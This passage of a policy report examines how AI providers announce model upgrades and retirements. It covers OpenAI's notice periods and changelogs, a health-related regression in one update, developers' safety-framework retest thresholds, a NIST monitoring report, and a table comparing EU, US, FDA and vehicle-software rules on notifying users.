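Before each update, the manufacturer has to check whether it affects any feature the authorities approved, such as braking or steering. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority, which may require an extension or a new approval. For over-the-air updates, the manufacturer also has to tell the vehicle's user beforehand what the update is for, what it will change and how long it will take. Afterwards it has to report whether the update worked and describe the changes. The regulation gives the user no general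 right to refuse.

It also covers how software is identified. Software that matters for approval carries an identification number that an inspector can read from the car. The manufacturer has to change this number when an update affects the approval. For each number, the manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions before and after an update, with data for checking that nobody has altered the files. These records are much like the chain of custody that hosted AI models lack, and an inspector with access to the car can check them.

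### Pinned versions and retirement notices

Where the law doesn't give operators a right to refuse an upgrade, a provider may still let them refuse by offering snapshots, which developers often call pinned versions. Operators can use a snapshot only until the provider retires it.

How much notice providers give varies widely, even within one company. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice before removing GPT-4o in February 2026, 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*. On 10 November, it gave users of ChatGPT's older voice modes 31 days' notice, according to the Slovak edition of its release notes, *Poznámky k vydaniu*. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March, it automatically continued existing conversations on newer models.

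These dates are for ChatGPT. OpenAI did not change its API when it retired GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 from ChatGPT, so developers had longer. An operator can also sometimes gain time by switching hosts. Abraham and Bucknall found that Cohere retired one of its models from its own service in September 2025, while Amazon's cloud service kept offering it for another eleven months.

A hospital that needs three months to test a replacement could manage with 90 days' notice, but not with 15. Before building on a snapshot, an operator should therefore find out how much notice it will get.

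### Announcements that come late or say little

Changelogs are the main way companies tell people about upgrades. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of nine providers flag safety-relevant changes in their changelogs, and two publish machine-readable changelogs. Of the seven with a comparable chatbot, only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog.

Even a detailed release log can be late or incomplete. OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's thinking time for GPT-5.2 on 10 January 2026 and listed the change in an entry dated 4 February. It had meant to reduce only the two lower settings but accidentally reduced the "Extended" setting too. It restored that setting on 4 February and announced the restoration the same day, so subscribers who used it got a stronger system under the same name. In June 2025 OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini, deployed less than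 a week earlier, because its monitoring had detected more flagged content. The release notes contain no entry for that deployment.

Safety documents can come later still. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5 meant to improve its answers to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) appeared 24 days later and reported that the update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%.

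Some announcements are prompt but don't let readers judge how much has changed. On 16 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 Pro became faster and better at using tools, and gained the ability to run several agents in parallel. The model's name stayed the same, and the entry gives no test scores.

A score is also less useful if it compares the wrong versions. When OpenAI improved GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, it reported that answers with at least one factual error were about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. That figure is useful to people switching from GPT-5.5 Instant, but it does not show existing GPT-5.6 Sol users how their model had changed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) adds that the new version was available only in ChatGPT's ordinary chat, so one name now covered two versions.

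### The GPT-6 Luna update

OpenAI was much more open about its 29 October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna, which made answers shorter and less flattering. It had published a safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with the original version on 7 October. The addendum for the update compared the two versions by date and disclosed the rise in factual errors.

Infobae reports that the update reached people on the free and low-cost Go plans and those who used ChatGPT without logging in. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only after they ran out of GPT-6 messages. Besides the lower scores on general health questions, the score on OpenAI's mental-health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The new score had a standard error, a measure of chance variation, of about 0.97. If the old score had the same standard error, the drop is more than twice the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to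 be chance.

This is a good model for disclosing an update because it names both versions, uses the right comparison and reports losses as well as gains. But the addendum shows the rates of factual error only in a chart, without figures. Infobae also reports a complaint from the technology site Mixed that OpenAI published no comparative results for the reduction in flattery. People could therefore learn more about what had worsened than about the improvement OpenAI had announced.

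The update was also easy to miss. The *ChatGPT release notes*, as of about 30 October, had no entry for it, though they listed higher usage limits for paying customers on the same day. OpenAI keeps a separate log of model changes, where the update presumably appeared. Someone who used the free chatbot for health questions would have had to find that log, and then the addendum, to learn that the chatbot was now wrong more often.

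### Company thresholds for testing again

Large developers also have safety frameworks that call for extra safeguards when a model reaches set capability thresholds. OpenAI's has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three GPT-5.6 models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks, but not for AI self-improvement. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical rating, for a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. That rating required stronger safeguards.

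With so few levels, a model can improve a great deal without reaching the next one, so the frameworks also need rules for when to test again. Under its first framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic used similar figures before switching to a broader judgement about whether a model is significantly more capable. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covers minor updates if they bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, but the company has to run some tests to find out whether they do.

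These commitments used to be voluntary, but SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The fines make it riskier to skip a promised test, but they may also encourage developers to promise less. Because the frameworks concern catastrophic risks, a provider could comply fully without telling operators about other capability gains, such as a model becoming better at accounting.

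### Monitoring without agreed standards

An operator that gets no notice of an upgrade could look to official standards for help in monitoring the system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examines what help is available but sets no requirements. It draws on three workshops with experts from government, industry and universities, and on a review of 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and large-scale effects on society.

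Participants complained that they had no trusted standards to monitor against. One said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check new features before they went into use. Others asked who should monitor, how often to retest, and when a new AI feature is too minor to monitor. Rao and colleagues say it is an open question what should trigger a new evaluation. An operator that tries to fill gaps in the law with its own tests therefore has to devise most of the method itself.

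The report also discusses performance changes mostly as degradation and drift, so a monitoring programme designed to detect those could miss upgrades, as ordinary regression tests do.

### The rules compared

| Rule | What triggers it | Who must be told | When | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (dates subject to delay) | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose | An outside assessor in some cases; customers through revised instructions | New assessment before the changed system goes into use | The assessor, if there is one |
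| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A change that makes the documentation out of date | Companies that build on the model; the AI Office on request | No fixed deadline | Nobody |
| Commission's compute threshold | Another company's modification uses over a third of the original training computation | The same as for other general-purpose models | No fixed deadline | Nobody |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | A change that undermines the case that systemic risks are acceptable | The AI Office | Risk assessment before a deliberate change; report within days of its update | No operator |
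| EU Digital Content Directive | A change beyond what keeps the service as promised | Consumers | In advance if the harm is more than minor | Consumers can leave if the harm is more than minor |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | The public | Before or at release | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same as in California | The public | Before or at release | Nobody |
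| US ban on unfair or deceptive practices | A broken promise or an unfair change | Affected customers | Before the change, to be safe | Customers, for some changes to the use of their data |
| FDA change control plan | Planned changes to a medical device | The FDA; users through labelling | FDA before approval; users with the update | The FDA |
| UN Regulation 156 | A vehicle software update | The approval authority if approved features change; the vehicle's user | Before, and the user again afterwards | The authority |
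| OpenAI's retirement notices for ChatGPT | The end of an old model or feature | Users | 15 to 90 days before in the cases above | Nobody, once the old version is gone |

The biggest gap is for businesses that use hosted models for ordinary work. Suppose a provider doubles its model's default reasoning effort, and an accounting firm's invoice system starts to resolve disputed bills that it used to pass to staff. The firm isn't a consumer, and processing invoices isn't normally a high-risk use. The change involves no training, breaks no promise in the contract and may not affect any catastrophic risk. None of these rules requires the provider to tell the firm. The same is true if the provider improves the system prompt, sends more requests to a stronger model, runs several attempts per answer or switches a model alias to slightly better weights. The rules also don't require anyone to tell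 the firm if its own agent saves a new skill. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents that change while in use.
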